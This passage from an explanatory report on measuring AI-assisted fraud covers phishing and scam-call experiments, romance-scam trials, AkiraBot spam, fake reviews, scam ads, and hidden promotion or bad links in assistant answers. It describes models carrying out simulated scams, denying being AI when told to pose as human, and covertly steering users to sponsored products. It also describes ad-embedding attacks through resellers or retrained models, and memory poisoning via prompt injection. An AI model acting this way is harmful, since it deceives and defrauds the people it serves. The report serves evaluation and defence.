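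The paper also reports a "success rate" of 94.3% for GPT-4, in a table on the cost of generating emails. The model succeeded in 99 of 105 attempts (seven kinds of attack, five kinds of personal information and three users). The paper doesn't define success, but it probably means that the model produced a usable email, since elsewhere the paper describes prompts as successful when they produce one. Nobody received the emails, so the figure can't be a click rate. Using it in a profit estimate in place of the 10% click rate from Braunschweig would inflate the estimated income more than ninefold.

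The success rate and the judges' scores rank the models differently. Llama 3.3 succeeded in 66.7% of attempts and Gemma 7B in 60.0%, but the judges found 96% of Gemma's emails persuasive and 78% of Llama's.

### When a model plays the victim

One way to test how a fraud unfolds over a conversation, which grading single emails can't show, is to have the model carry out a scam on a simulated victim. In *ScamAgents* (2025), Badhe split each scam call into four steps. The simulated victim interrupted, asked for proof or tried to end the conversation. A call counted as a full success if the system completed all four steps without refusing or breaking down. Llama 3 70B had the highest full-success rate, at 74%. Like a compliance rate, this measures whether the model will carry the scam through to the end, not whether a person would have believed it.

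Payment is a clearer outcome to measure. In the marketplace scam in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, one model tries to get money from another, and a tester using this design can count how often the buyer pays. But the money is imaginary, and the buyer's caution depends on its training and instructions. The same seller could do well against one buyer and badly against another, so testers should run every seller against several different buyers and check whether the sellers' ranking stays the same.

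*Game of Phones* (2026) has models play phone scammers and "scam-baiters", who pose as victims to waste a scammer's time. According to the paper, tactics that work on its baiters would probably fail on real victims, who respond to psychological pressure. It gives this as a reason not to worry much about misuse of the research. But a scammer that fails against a simulated victim might still succeed against a frightened person.

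### Scoring deception across a conversation

A scammer can mislead someone without saying anything false, so counting false statements isn't enough to measure deception. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, compared five ways to score deception. They had models hold conversations in which a seller promoted a house viewing, a nutritionist gave advice, a charity worker asked for a donation, or two parties bargained over items. The listener was also a model and wasn't told to be suspicious.

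Three of the scores look at the speaker's messages: the share that a judge model considers deceptive, the average rating for deceptiveness, and the share that contain false information. A fourth, "deceptive regret", measures how much the listener's beliefs change, whether towards the truth or away from it. The researchers' own score, "belief misalignment", measures how much further from the truth the listener ends up:

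belief misalignment = (E₁ − E₀) / n

Here E₀ is the total gap between the listener's beliefs and the truth at the start, E₁ is the gap at the end, and n is the number of messages from the speaker. Suppose a house has no garage. The buyer is 50% sure at first that it has one, and 90% sure after four messages from the seller. The score is (0.9 − 0.5) / 4, or 0.1, even if the seller only talked about how easy it is to park.

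The researchers asked 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 conversations were. Belief misalignment correlated most strongly with their ratings, at 0.79, followed by deceptive regret at 0.74. The three scores for messages correlated at 0.58 to 0.67. Belief misalignment's small lead over deceptive regret could easily be chance, because there were only 60 conversations.

The choice of score can reverse which of two tasks appears more deceptive. The judge labelled 40% of messages deceptive in the bargaining task and 17% in the charity task, but by belief misalignment, charity was the most deceptive of the four tasks and bargaining the least. Although the paper recommends belief misalignment, its finding that models deceive in about 26% of turns matches the average share of messages the judge labelled deceptive.

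Another weakness of belief misalignment in fraud tests is that it counts every fact equally. For example, a fake supplier might email a bookkeeper about five facts, each of which she starts out 50% sure of. After five messages she correctly believes four of them, but she is certain of a false bank account number. The total gap between her beliefs and the truth has fallen from 2.5 to 1, so the score is −0.3 and the conversation seems to have informed her, even though she sends the money to a criminal. A fraud test should therefore separately score the belief that the payment depends on.

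The researchers also trained a small Llama model to reduce its belief misalignment in the house task. It scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard version trained to follow instructions. The improvement is large, but they used the same score for training and testing, so the result doesn't show that the new model would mislead people less.

### Phone scams with volunteers

People can also play the victim, using invented secrets instead of their own. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo et al., 2024) describes ViKing, a system that made scam calls using a version of GPT-4 and a synthetic voice. The researchers paid 240 people to play a secretary at a fictional company and answer three calls, one of them a scam. The scam caller tried to get the chief executive's phone number, the secretary's password or her social security number. Participants didn't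 know that the callers were AI systems or that one was malicious.

The researchers divided participants into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the last.

| Instructions to participants | Gave away the secret |
|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Don't share sensitive information with unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of such information | 23 of 60 (38%) |
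| The company has suffered scam calls, and staff must protect its information | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Overall, 52% gave away the secret, but the rate depended heavily on the instructions. An attack cost about 39 cents, or roughly 75 cents per secret obtained.

Real employees might do better or worse. Participants had nothing to lose by giving away fictional data, and their job was to help callers. Of the 116 who didn't give away the secret, 48 put the caller off, for example by suggesting an email or a transfer to a colleague. The system then hung up, but a real scammer could follow up.

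Researchers who want to know whether people noticed the AI should ask before revealing it. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) argues that earlier work on automated scam calls neglected how people perceive the voices. Figueiredo and colleagues did ask about this. Before the reveal, 30% of participants said that the voice or manner of speaking was unusual, while afterwards 82% said that they had recognised an AI immediately or after a few exchanges. The questions differed, but hindsight probably explains part of the gap.

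*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) tested whether a voice system could do the technical work of a scam. The researchers played a gullible victim and checked the outcome on real websites, for example by confirming that a bank transfer had gone through. The experiment shows what the system can do with a cooperative victim, but it does not measure how many people would cooperate. The researchers ran each scam only five times, so even five successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 55%.

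Both experiments used 2024 technology. Some participants could tell ViKing was an AI from its pauses and interruptions, and newer voice systems may have fewer of these problems.

### A week of staged friendship

Romance scammers spend weeks building trust before suggesting a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with human operators at this stage. The researchers told 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for a week. One of the two was actually a system, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that added typing errors and delays to its messages. The human operators had six hours of training, and both they and the system followed a plan drawn from real scammers' playbooks but kept the conversations platonic.

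At the end of the week, participants trusted the model more than the human partner on the researchers' combined scale (p = 0.007). They also sent the model 70% to 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the model and 18% for the human.

The result for trust is stronger than the result for the app. The app percentages correspond to about ten people who obeyed the model and four who obeyed the human. Because everyone had both partners, that difference would be significant on a standard test only if all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the model. The model recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some participants may just have preferred the productivity app. Randomly choosing which app each partner recommended would have solved this.

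The human partners were also not professional scammers, who the researchers say would probably do better because they have months of practice. The experiment therefore shows that a model can beat briefly trained amateurs, which is easier than beating a criminal gang. Because participants were required to chat every day for a week, the experiment also can't show whether they would have replied to a stranger or stayed in touch for months.

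The test does match the part of the job that a gang would most likely automate. In the scam operations that Gressel and colleagues investigated, junior workers build trust with the victim, then pass the victim to senior staff, who get the money. A model that only built trust, and didn't ask for a payment, could therefore still be useful to such a gang.

Asking the partner whether it is an AI would not have helped. The researchers put five versions of that question to Claude 3.7, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking each model each version 20 times. When instructed to pose as a human, none admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts.

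### Checking a substitute against real clicks

A tester can check how useful a rating or a model judge is by trying it on emails whose click rates are already known, mainly to see whether it ranks them in the same order as the click rates. A rank correlation measures this, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

Testing a judge takes more than a handful of emails. Bethany and colleagues tested three topics, and a judge that guessed at random would put them in the right order one time in six. With eight emails, as in the company trial by Lain and colleagues, the correlation between the judge's order and the right one has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. With 20 emails, about 0.45 is enough. Statistical significance only shows that the judge does better than guessing, and a judge that replaces trials should do much better.

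The click rates also have to be reliable, or a good judge might seem to rank the emails wrongly. The best emails to use are ones that each went to many hundreds of randomly chosen people at the same organisation. They should be unpublished, because a model may have seen published results in its training data.

The emails used to check a judge should also resemble the ones the tester wants to compare. A judge could rank fluent emails above clumsy ones and still be useless for choosing between two fluent ones. Current models all write fluently, so a check on old spam would prove little.

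Researchers have compared some human ratings with behaviour. According to *Engineered Persuasion*, the Phishing Email Suspicion Test compares suspicion ratings from the laboratory with the results of sending emails to real inboxes, though it treats the two as distinct measures. In the ViKing experiment, if we pick one participant at random from those who gave away the secret and one from those who didn't, the first rated the caller as more credible about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%, so the ratings were only weakly related to behaviour. Participants also gave the ratings after the call, and some may have rated the caller as credible to justify what they had done.

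The evidence for model judges is weaker. Pourabbas Vafa et al. and Abdulhai et al. both checked their judges against people's opinions of the text. These checks do not show whether those opinions predict what people do.

A judge that ranks emails correctly still can't estimate a click rate by itself. The tester also needs emails whose click rates at the same organisation are known. If a new email scores between two with click rates of 5% and 9%, its own rate there will probably be in or near that range.

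Simulated victims are harder to check, because nobody can run a real scam for comparison. The staged calls allow a partial check. A tester could give a simulated secretary the same four sets of instructions as the ViKing volunteers and see whether the share of secrets it gives away falls from about 77% to 33%, as it did for them. If the warnings make no difference, the simulated secretary is a poor stand-in for a person.

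## Measuring AI-written spam and deceptive advertising aimed at people

Most advertising is legal, so testers can't treat every AI-written ad as an attack the way they can with phishing messages. Whether an ad breaks the rules depends largely on facts outside its text, such as whether the recipient agreed to receive it, who paid for it and whether the customer praising the product exists. Testers therefore need records and field measurements as well as the text.

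### Turning the law into something to count

US and EU rules differ most on consent. The EU's ePrivacy Directive generally requires sellers to get people's consent before sending them marketing emails, with an exception for existing customers. The US CAN-SPAM Act lets sellers email people until they opt out. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act, also tells senders to identify themselves truthfully, write an honest subject line, mark the message as an ad and give a postal address. Each email that breaks these rules can cost the sender up to $53,088.

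| Subject | US rule | EU rule | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk email | Stop within 10 business days of an objection | Get consent first | Test addresses that still get mail after the deadline (US), or recipients with no record of consent (EU) |
| Payment | Disclose it clearly and conspicuously | Mark each ad on a platform and name who paid | Paid messages with a label that readers can't miss |
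| Reviews | No invented reviewers or experiences | No false reviews | Reviews that match no real customer |
| Endorsement and identity | No false celebrity testimonials or posing as another business | No false endorsements or claims about who the seller is | Ads whose supposed endorser or brand denies any involvement |

A seller who emails a million strangers could commit no violations under US law and a million under EU law, so a tester has to say which law a violation count is based on.

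The US rule on reviews, printed in full with the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), defines disclosure precisely enough for testers to count the labels that meet it. An online disclosure must be unavoidable, so a label doesn't qualify if readers have to click a link or hover over an icon to see it. But people can overlook even a visible label. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026), a study of ads styled as news articles, cites an experiment in which only 9% of 800 adults recognised such ads. Testers should therefore measure how many readers realise they are looking at an ad, as well as how many ads carry a label.

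A review is fake if the reviewer doesn't exist, didn't use the product or didn't have the experience described, regardless of who or what wrote the text. Software that detects machine-written text would therefore flag a real customer's honest opinion if she asked a model to write it up, and miss a fake review that a fraudster wrote by hand.

Software can count some other violations. *From UI to Code* (2026) describes a tool that found 383 violations in 2,047 mobile apps that carry Meta's ads: 97 in where ads appeared, 86 in how users could interact with them and 200 in their content. The researchers checked ten findings for each category of rule, and all were correct. Ten out of ten is still compatible with an error rate of up to 26%, and the check couldn't reveal violations that the tool had missed. The tests also needed Meta's authorisation, because testing live ads creates false views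 and clicks, which is itself a kind of ad fraud.

### AkiraBot

One of the best-documented cases of AI-written spam is AkiraBot, a program that posted sales messages in the contact forms and chat boxes of small and medium-sized businesses' websites. SentinelLabs, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, described it in *AkiraBot*, published on 9 April 2025 according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1365* (2026). The program's oldest files date from September 2024, when it was called Shopbot and probably targeted online shops built with Shopify. Later versions also targeted sites built with GoDaddy and Wix, and contact forms in general.

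The messages promoted search engine optimisation, a service meant to move a website up the search results, under the names Akira and ServiceWrap. 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web with SEO Spam* puts the price at about $30 a month and calls the service a scam.

AkiraBot copied text from each target website and sent it to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a rough outline of the sales message. The model's reply named the site and briefly described it, so the owner might think a person had looked at it.

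The program's logs for January 2025 record at least 80,000 successfully spammed sites and about 11,000 failures, a success rate of about 88%. The logs list more than 420,000 targeted sites in total, but the outcome at the other 330,000 or so is unclear, so dividing 80,000 by 420,000 to get 19% may understate the success rate. "Success" means only that the program recorded a message as submitted, and the logs don't show how many site owners read it or bought anything.

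The text cost little to generate. In 2024 OpenAI charged 15 cents per million input tokens (word fragments) and 60 cents per million output tokens for GPT-4o-mini. If each message took 1,500 input tokens and 150 output tokens, the text for all 420,000 sites cost about $130, which five monthly customer payments would cover. The operator also paid for services to get past the sites' anti-bot checks, so the full cost was higher.

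As with personalised phishing, writing a new message for each site weakens filters that look for repeated text. These filters store a fingerprint of each reported message and block later copies. If a spammer is sending the same message to 1,000 sites and the first ten owners report it, the filter can protect the other 990, but not if every message is different.

The messages still had to direct readers to a website. SentinelOne lists 34 domains used to sell the services, or one for roughly every 2,400 spammed sites, and calls them the easiest thing to block. It thinks the unique wording probably helped the spam get through, but it didn't test this. A tester could do so by sending messages to their own contact forms, all with the same offer and link, but half with fixed wording and half with unique wording. They could then report some of the messages as spam and compare how many later ones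 of each kind arrive.

One spammer can also look like thousands when each message is worded differently. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) therefore groups scam reports that share an IP address, domain, email address or phone number. One group led to counterfeit sellers who impersonated brands such as Sundance Catalogue in Facebook and Instagram ads. The method can wrongly merge scammers who use the same hosting company, and it can split up the reports about a scammer who changes all these details each time. Even so, it estimates the number of operators better than counting different texts does.

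### Fake reviews

Akira and ServiceWrap had many five-star reviews on the website Trustpilot. The reviewers had typically posted one other review, one to five days earlier, and their reviews made similar points in different words. SentinelOne suspects that the operator generated some of the reviews but couldn't confirm it.

US regulators have recently focused on businesses that use fake reviews rather than on tools that can write them. In September 2024 the FTC brought a complaint against Rytr, whose AI writing service had a feature for generating reviews. The FTC said that the service added specific details unrelated to what the user had entered, and that some subscribers produced tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed to an order banning it from offering a review-writing service.

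The agency withdrew that order on 22 December 2025, as Alston & Bird's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* reports. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC argues that the complaint did not allege that anyone had published the reviews, and that the tool has honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. The agency was also acting on the Trump administration's instruction to reconsider orders that burden AI innovation.

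On the same day, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies. *Keeping it Real* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the letters as the agency's first step in enforcing the review rule. Two cases followed in spring 2026. The FTC proposed an order against the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed as making children taller. According to the National Law Review, the alleged tactics included fake reviews by employees and praise from invented social media profiles. In May, the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it had created thousands of listings for nonexistent repair companies and used fake five-star reviews to dilute real one-star ones.

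The FTC's account of the Premium Home Service case doesn't mention AI, and it dates the company's use of invented business names to at least 2018, before language models could write convincing reviews, so such cases are poor evidence of how much AI has added to the problem. A review site could measure this by posting model-written and human-written reviews on dummy product pages and comparing how many its filters remove. Outside testers would need the site's help, because fake reviews on live pages would mislead customers.

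### Scam advertisements on social media

Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). More than 40% of the people who lost money this way said it started when they ordered something they had seen in an ad. Research cited by the agency found that only 4.8% of victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Dividing $2.1 billion by 4.8% would put total losses at $44 billion, but that is probably too high, because people who lose a lot are presumably more likely to complain. The figures don't separate AI-made ads from others.

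The most detailed figures on how often people see scam ads come from internal Meta documents, which Reuters described in articles reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. One document estimated that users saw "higher risk" scam ads 15 billion times a day, and another put Meta's revenue from these ads at about $7 billion a year. Together, the figures imply that advertisers got nearly 800 views per dollar.

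A third estimate was that scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of Meta's revenue in 2024, or $16 billion. This covers more than fraud, such as illegal gambling and banned medical products. Meta called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure.

Horwitz also tested Meta's checks. In November 2025 he placed ads through advertising agencies, asking people whether they wanted a 10% weekly return on their money. Lawyers approved the ads, and he told everyone who responded that he was a reporter. The ads reached more than 20,000 people in a week and drew well over 100 clicks and more than three dozen inquiries within four days. On his planned budget of about $300, each click cost at most about $3 and each inquiry about $8, plus fees of up to $30 for each account.

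A click cost about ten times as much as in the German trial of automated phishing emails. But an advertiser doesn't need a list of addresses, and someone who writes to ask about an investment is probably closer to paying than someone who has only clicked a link.

Meta's own software offered to make the ads more persuasive. It generated ten variants, including one that offered people "tired of living paycheck to paycheck" a steady weekly income. Horwitz declined them, partly because some made false claims. Testers who check only chatbots will miss models built into advertising tools like this one.

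In October 2026, the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office announced a lawsuit accusing Meta of helping to create and refine fraudulent ads (*Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) describes an earlier case in which Meta argued that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content.

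### The measures an evaluation needs

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages placed per dollar | Messages accepted, divided by all costs | Counting only the cost of the text |
| Share removed, and how quickly | Deceptive ads removed, divided by all deceptive ads, with the time and views before removal | Leaving out ads the platform missed |
| Share correctly labelled | Paid messages with an unavoidable label, divided by all paid messages | Labels that readers don't notice |
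| Complaints per thousand | Complaints for every 1,000 messages delivered | Convincing messages that draw few complaints |
| Legitimate advertisers wrongly blocked | Honest advertisers blocked, divided by all honest advertisers | Trusting the platform's view of who is honest |

The share of violating ads that a platform removes is especially easy to get wrong. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* says the company blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads, 602 million of them under the policies most closely associated with scams. It stopped more than 99% of the 8.3 billion before anyone saw them. Elsewhere the report says Google blocked more than 99% of "policy-violating ads", a much stronger claim because it also covers the ads Google missed. If Google had missed a billion violating ads, the true figure would be about 88%. Testers can avoid this problem by placing known test ads with the platform's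 permission.

The result also depends on whose definition of a bad ad the tester uses. Singapore's police gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. A platform that enforced its rules perfectly could therefore still leave up most of what the police consider scams.

Testers outside a platform often search its public ad archive, but the platform can clean up the results beforehand. Meta worked out which keywords people in Japan were using to find scam ads in its archive, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the suspicious results. Eventually the searches found nothing for four days. Meta points out that this also removed the ads from its platforms. But the clean results were little evidence about scams that used other words, so testers should choose new search terms each time and keep them private.

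*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) measures the time from posting to removal, using an EU database of platforms' moderation decisions. Platforms' own reports usually measure from the first complaint instead. If an ad runs for nine days before anyone complains and is removed a day later, the delay is ten days by the first method and one by the second. Neither method covers ads that are never removed, so a tester should report those separately. Views before removal also matter, because an ad can reach most of its audience within hours.

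Complaints can fall even when fraud does not. Meta says that user reports of scam ads fell by 58% in 18 months, which may well reflect real progress. But people also stop reporting when their reports lead to nothing, and in 2023 Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages. Better-written ads might also draw fewer complaints while costing victims more money. Testers should therefore also have people review a random sample of ads.

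Platforms publish little about the honest advertisers they block. Google says it cut incorrect suspensions by 80% in 2025. According to PPC Land, Google's total suspensions fell from 39.2 million to 24.9 million. If both figures are right, the share of suspensions made in error fell by nearly 70%. Google doesn't give the number of errors, so the share itself is unknown.

Meta's documents show that the company bans advertisers only if its systems estimate at least a 95% chance that they are committing fraud. If those estimates are accurate, at most one in 20 banned advertisers is honest, but an advertiser with a 90% chance of being a fraudster can keep advertising at a higher price. Because of this trade-off, an evaluation should report how many scammers and how many honest advertisers a platform would block at several thresholds.

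Stopping an ad in one country can also move it to another. After Taiwan made platforms verify all advertisers, its digital ministry reported a 96% fall in investment scam ads, though it had introduced other measures too. In Meta's tests, verification cut scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it. But Meta's system showed the blocked ads more often elsewhere, so a test limited to Taiwan would have overstated the benefit.

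### Why a refusal test is weak here

AkiraBot's operator told the model to act as an assistant that writes marketing messages, and the model did so. Sales teams make similar requests every day. As with phishing emails, the harm came from sending the messages in bulk to people who hadn't asked for them, so it wasn't visible in any single request. OpenAI bans the use of its models for spam and disabled the API key involved after SentinelOne shared its findings. The program's versions had used only two keys in total, so OpenAI could see the volume of requests, although a legitimate marketing agency might produce a similar pattern.

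Some requests ask for deceptive content, such as a testimonial from a celebrity who has never used the product. A refusal test can cover these, but it will miss deceptive claims that the model adds when responding to an honest request.

Testers can measure unsupported claims in ads and reviews by giving the model a short list of facts, asking it for an ad or a review, and counting the claims that the facts don't support. Suppose a customer says only that her kettle works well, and the model writes that it boils quietly and has lasted three years. If she posts the review without checking it, she will unintentionally mislead people. The number of invented claims per 100 reviews would be more useful than a refusal rate, because it also works for models that never refuse.

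## Measuring advertising and phishing links inside AI assistants' answers

Unlike spam, promotion in an AI assistant's answer has no visible sender, so someone who asks which accounting program to buy can't see who influenced the answer. The company that runs the assistant may not know about the promotion either. Some harmful answers, such as those that give a wrong login address, don't involve an advertiser. Testers can measure both problems, but for advertising they usually need a baseline to compare answers with, because a paid recommendation and an honest one can use the same words.

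### How promotion gets into an answer

Guo, Tang and Huang (2025), in *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents*, describe two routes for what they call Advertisement Embedding Attacks. In the first, the attacker runs or hacks a reseller, a service that passes users' requests on to models such as ChatGPT or Gemini, often at a lower price. The attacker can then add instructions to a request or edit the reply on its way back. In the second, the attacker downloads a popular open-weight model, retrains it on promotional answers and uploads the altered version for others to use.

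They list five groups of victims. Users get misleading answers, and the companies behind the models are blamed for them. Developers of open-weight models, the sites that host those models, and honest resellers whose servers the attacker has hacked can likewise lose people's trust.

To demonstrate the reseller route, the researchers sent questions to Gemini 2.5 along with hidden instructions and a list of false or promotional answers. In all six examples they show, Gemini gave the answer from the list, and one of these recommended a gambling site. For the other route, they retrained three small open-weight models. This took an hour on a consumer graphics card, and the models then reproduced almost 100% of the planted answers. Both attacks clearly need few resources. But the researchers don't measure how often promotion would appear when users ask questions that aren't on the attacker's list,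 as most users would.

As a defence, Guo and colleagues suggest a standing instruction that tells the model to ignore orders to insert promotion. They say it works against resellers but not against retrained models, though they give no success rate. The instruction can't help if the reseller edits the reply after the model has written it. A proper test would count how often the instruction stops promotion and how often it makes the model ignore a legitimate order, such as a shop telling its own assistant to recommend the shop's goods.

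An attacker who controls neither the model nor the connection can still use prompt injection, which plants instructions in text the assistant reads. These instructions usually affect only that conversation. But many assistants save facts and preferences between conversations, and an instruction saved this way can influence answers weeks later.

Microsoft (2026) found ordinary companies exploiting this memory through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, a technique it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Among links in 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different such requests from 31 companies, including health and finance businesses and a security vendor.

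These figures are for attempts, and Microsoft gives no success rate. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that some attacks on its own assistant, Copilot, no longer work. A tester could measure the success rate by clicking such a button from a fresh account, checking whether the instruction appears in the saved memory, and asking for product recommendations in new conversations. Testers should report the share of attempts that reach the memory separately from the share of later answers that change, because an assistant may store an instruction without acting on it.

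Advertising that a provider sells is different, because the provider knows about it and can label it. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI and Perplexity for an approach that adds a matching ad and leaves the answer unchanged. A tester with access to an ad-free version can check whether the answer stays the same. If advertisers can influence the answer itself and users don't know, the advertising is unauthorised even though the provider agreed to it.

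### Five measures and a clean copy

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Insertion rate | Share of answers that promote the product, minus the same share for a clean copy |
| Disclosure rate | Answers with a clear ad label, divided by all answers known to contain an ad |
| Notice rate | Share of users who name the promoted product as promoted, minus the share who do so when nobody is promoting it |
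| Shift in choices | Share of users who choose the promoted product, minus the share who choose it without promotion |
| Malicious links per thousand | Answers with at least one link to a malicious page, for every 1,000 answers |

The clean copy depends on how the promotion might have got in. To check a reseller, a tester can put the same questions to the same model through the model's own provider. For a downloaded model, the clean copy is the original developer's release. For planted text, it is the same page without that text, and for a poisoned memory, it is the same account after the tester has cleared the memory.

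Suppose a reseller's model recommends a certain accounting program in 90 of 500 answers, and the clean copy recommends it in 40 of 500. The insertion rate is 10 percentage points (18% − 8%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 14. Without the clean copy, the tester would have blamed the reseller for the full 18%, including the 8% that occurs without the reseller's changes.

Testers often won't know which product to look for. They can count every brand in the answers, but if they compare 1,000 brands at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will seem to differ by chance. Retesting those 50 with new questions will eliminate most of the false alarms. The questions also need to cover many topics, because an attacker can tell the model to mention a product only when it suits the conversation, as Guo and colleagues did.

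Malicious links are rarer than brand names, so testers need more answers to measure how often they appear. If a tester finds none in 1,000 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about three per thousand, by the same 3/n rule that applies to refusals.

### What users notice and what they choose

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inferred users' interests from their messages and worked matching products into its answers. They divided 179 people between a version without ads, one with unlabelled ads and one with labelled ads. Even with a disclosure on the screen, 49% of people noticed no ads. Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, so a company that relies on satisfaction ratings could conclude that hidden ads improve its assistant. Once participants learned about the ads, they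 found them manipulative and trusted the chatbot less.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 and told them they would receive it. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

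| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

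The detection score is based on the books that participants named as promoted. It is the average share of those books that were actually sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

The paper's main finding is that persuasion nearly tripled sponsored choices compared with search. The neutral chatbot is a better baseline than search because it differs from the persuasive chatbot only in its instructions. Compared with the neutral chatbot, persuasion shifted choices by 34 percentage points. The five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did not differ significantly from one another.

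People chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of one, so the labels may have helped a little. The researchers tested the labelled chatbot about two weeks after the unlabelled one, on newly recruited people, which makes a small difference harder to interpret. The labels didn't solve the problem, as more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

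The published figures imply that about 12% of search users also reported bias, though they identified the sponsored books hardly better than chance. A notice rate should therefore count only people who name the promoted product, because asking only whether something seemed biased would count general suspicion as detection.

The shift may not be the same size for bigger purchases. In every condition, more than 60% of participants preferred a $1 bonus to the book they had chosen, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Most participants evidently didn't care much about their choice, and people who spend their own money on something important may be harder to steer. Salvi and colleagues instead emphasise that participants who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else, and take this as a sign of genuine conviction.

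The chatbots also steered people by attaching caveats and warnings to non-sponsored books much more often than to sponsored ones. Of all their tactics, this one was most strongly associated with people choosing sponsored books. Neither a "Sponsored" label nor a count of how often a product appears reveals this tactic, so testers should also compare how the suspect system and the clean copy describe rival products.

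An ad's position affects which version of an answer people prefer, even when the rest of the answer stays the same. Ai and colleagues took 258 conversations and moved one ad between four positions in each answer. They collected 18,576 human judgments on pairs of versions, half of them with the ad labelled. People tended to dislike the positions where ads were easiest to notice, and labels shifted their preference towards the end of the answer. A provider that places ads according to user preference may therefore put both the ads and their labels where fewer people see them.

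The researchers also tried eight leading models as substitutes for the human judges. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions. The models' preferences also differed systematically from people's, so testers still need to ask users to learn how they react to ads.

### Bad links without an advertiser

*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (Rashid, 2025) describes a test in which the security company Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. The answers contained 97 different domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand. Of the other 33 (34%), 28 were unregistered, parked or empty, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

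The figures count each domain once, however often the model suggested it, so they don't support Rashid's conclusion that the model gave the correct address two-thirds of the time. If a model gives a bank's real address in 99 of 100 answers and a wrong one in the other, half of the domains it suggested are wrong, but only 1% of its answers are.

Netcraft classified none of the 33 wrong domains as hosting a phishing page. But a criminal could register an unused address that models keep suggesting. Testers should therefore report wrong links and malicious links separately, and count both per answer.

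Netcraft also found an assistant linking to a phishing page that already existed. When its researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the login address of the bank Wells Fargo, the top link led to a fake page on a free hosting service. An assistant that searches the web can look up addresses instead of inventing them, but it can also return fake pages, so testers should run the same questions with search on and off.

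Programmers face a similar risk, because they may run a model's code without checking the addresses in it. In November 2024 a ChatGPT user lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency after running a script that sent his private key to a scam site. Scammers had spread documentation for their fake service across GitHub and other sites, where people and models could pick it up. Nobody had tampered with his conversation. Netcraft found at least five people who had copied code for the same service into their own projects.

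In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026) measured how often models include malicious web addresses in the code they write. They collected text from 28,570 known scam pages and had models turn it into about 265,000 coding requests, which they sent to four models. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained an address that at least one of three security services flagged as malicious. The researchers then selected 1,377 harmless requests for which all four models had returned a flagged address and tried them on seven models from 2025.

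| Model | Scam address, share of all requests | Requests blocked by a filter | Scam address, share of programs written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

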